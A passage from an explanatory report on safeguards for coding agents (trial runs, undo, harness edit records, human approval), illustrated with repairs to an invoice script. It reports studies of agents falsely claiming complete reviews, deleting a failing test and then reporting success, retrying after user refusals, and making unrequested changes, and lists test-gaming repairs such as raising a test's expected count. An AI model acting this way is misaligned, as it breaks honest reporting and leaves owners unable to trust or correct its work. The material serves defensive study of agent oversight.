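| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 0.6% |

Codex was the only coding agent in the test. It could read the project's code, but rarely did so before deciding. The standard was strict, because a report counted as vague if even one developer had doubts about it. But Codex only had to judge whether the report was clear enough. An agent told to fix the bug would probably decline even less often.

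Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones also act when they shouldn't. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave five recent models 200 tasks that required no change to the code, such as reports of bugs already fixed. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but it also made them sometimes decline to act on a bug that was only partly fixed.

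Asking questions also takes up the user's time. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several versions of a program and asks about the points on which they behave differently, but this produces many unnecessary questions. The method could work well for the invoice script. Some versions would skip the undated invoices and others would fill in a date, so the user would be asked what to do with them.

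The loop must also let the agent finish by asking a question or refusing. Otherwise, it will send the agent back to try again. The harness can refuse too. Yang and colleagues, for example, had INTACT refuse commands it couldn't deliver as written.

### Trial runs and undo

Running a repair on a copy first can expose a wrong result before it does any harm. Database programmers use *transactions* for a similar purpose, grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Li, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its system makes reversible changes on a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before applying the changes and releasing the held actions. The invoice script's emails would stay in the outbox until the check had passed.

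*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system by introducing faults while agents worked. The system recovered from the faults more cleanly and added only microseconds to each tool call. It also held back irreversible actions if someone had classified them correctly, but this protection fails if, for example, a developer labels an email tool as reversible.

This evidence covers crashes and interrupted work, not changes of intent. A trial run also can't fully imitate an outside service. For example, if the next step needs a booking number, the agent can't get one while the booking is still in the outbox.

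The alternative is to let an action go ahead but make it possible to undo. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that have one part to save whatever an undo will need, one to perform the action, and one to reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of its contents. Sending external mail and making a payment can't be reversed, so CoAgent's tools mark them as unrecoverable and the system delays them until earlier work is final. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some actions can be undone only for a limited time, and that cancelling a cloud service may not bring a refund.

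Some systems have a model write the undo steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these in reverse order after a failure. The compensating actions could also contain mistakes.

A more basic weakness of undo is that a silent change produces no error to trigger it, so somebody has to notice the mistake first. CoAgent deletes its saved data once the work is final, so an owner who discovers a wrong record a week later would be too late to use undo. Keeping the data for longer takes more storage but seems sensible, although this advice is based on reasoning alone.

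### A record of what changed

Developers could require the repairer to report what it changed. Truthful reports would make its changes visible, but agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this with OverclaimBench. Twelve models reviewed sets of documents or code, and the prompts asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

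By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one requested file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 96.2%.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

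The researchers designed these reviews to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to all tasks. Serious cases appear much less often in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the tests. Dealing with such a report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes in the conversations examined in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026).

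Models are also poor at identifying their own unnecessary changes. In the over-editing study, agents that audited their own patches found only 35.5% of the unneeded code.

The harness is a better source for the facts than the model's account, because it passes on every tool call. In the over-editing study, replaying the recorded file edits reproduced the final patch exactly in 96.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. A harness could produce a similar list of edits for every repair, with the old and new version of each changed line. For tool calls, it should record the command that arrived as well as the one the agent sent, since the two can differ.

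A list of edits doesn't show why the repairer made them. The repairer could add a reason beside each entry, and a missing reason would at least be visible. The evidence supports distrusting agents' reports, but it is still an inference that a record kept by the harness would lead people to catch more silent changes, and it would help only if somebody read it.

### Human approval

The last safeguard for an irreversible action is to ask a person first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this safeguard in 15 production systems. Most of these systems ask about every command or call. Others ask once about a whole plan, or only when an action would leave the *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely.

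Requiring approval seems to reduce out-of-scope actions. Qu and colleagues found them at rates of 0.2% to 4.5% with a harness that asks before continuing, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% with more permissive ones. Other differences between the harnesses may explain part of that gap.

The protection weakens when people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed every action in advance, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

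In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval seemed to reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver as much as trust. One interviewee also described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

Even attentive reviewers are inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. Approval is therefore another imperfect check, and reviewers need time to review changes well.

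Mathews and Nagappan calculated that using models to screen both the bug reports and the finished patches would cut the number of patches a developer has to review from 642 to 333. The number of wrong patches among them would fall from 405 to 142, but the filters would also discard 46 of the 237 correct ones.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests confirming the goal at the start, letting low-risk actions go ahead, and requesting approval only for risky ones. The paper also presents two plausible but so far unconfirmed hypotheses: people will review requests less closely as their number grows, and they will decide better when a request previews the action's effects.

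### The invoice repairs

The table shows how these safeguards would handle bad repairs of the invoice script, assuming that each works as intended (for example, that the agent asks when something is unclear).

| Bad repair | What would stop it | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct `isue_date` to `issue_date` | Giving the repairer the owner's request | Asking for a small edit, because this one adds a single letter |
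| Date the 40 undated invoices to 1970 | Asking about the missing dates, or showing the owner each due date before sending | A cap on tries, because this repair passes the first time |
| Skip the 40 invoices without reporting it | Asking about them, or having the owner read a record of the skipped invoices | Showing the owner the 120 waiting emails, because all of them are justified |
| Lower the limit from 30 days to 14 | Having the owner read a list of changed lines before sending | Undo, because nobody can take back an email |
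| Raise the test's expected number of emails to 160 | Restoring the original test before the check | Asking for a small edit, because this one changes a single number |
| Skip only invoice 417, which the test uses | A trial run on the whole table, which would crash at the next undated invoice | Making the tests read-only |

The silent skip is the hardest of these for the owner to spot, because every email in the outbox is correct. An approval request would have to show who was left out as well as who is included. The harness could run the repaired script on a copy of the table, hold the emails, and show the owner one page listing the 120 recipients, the 40 skipped invoices and the changed lines of the script. If the owner was away, the reminders would have to wait, but the owner could look up the 40 dates before any email went out.
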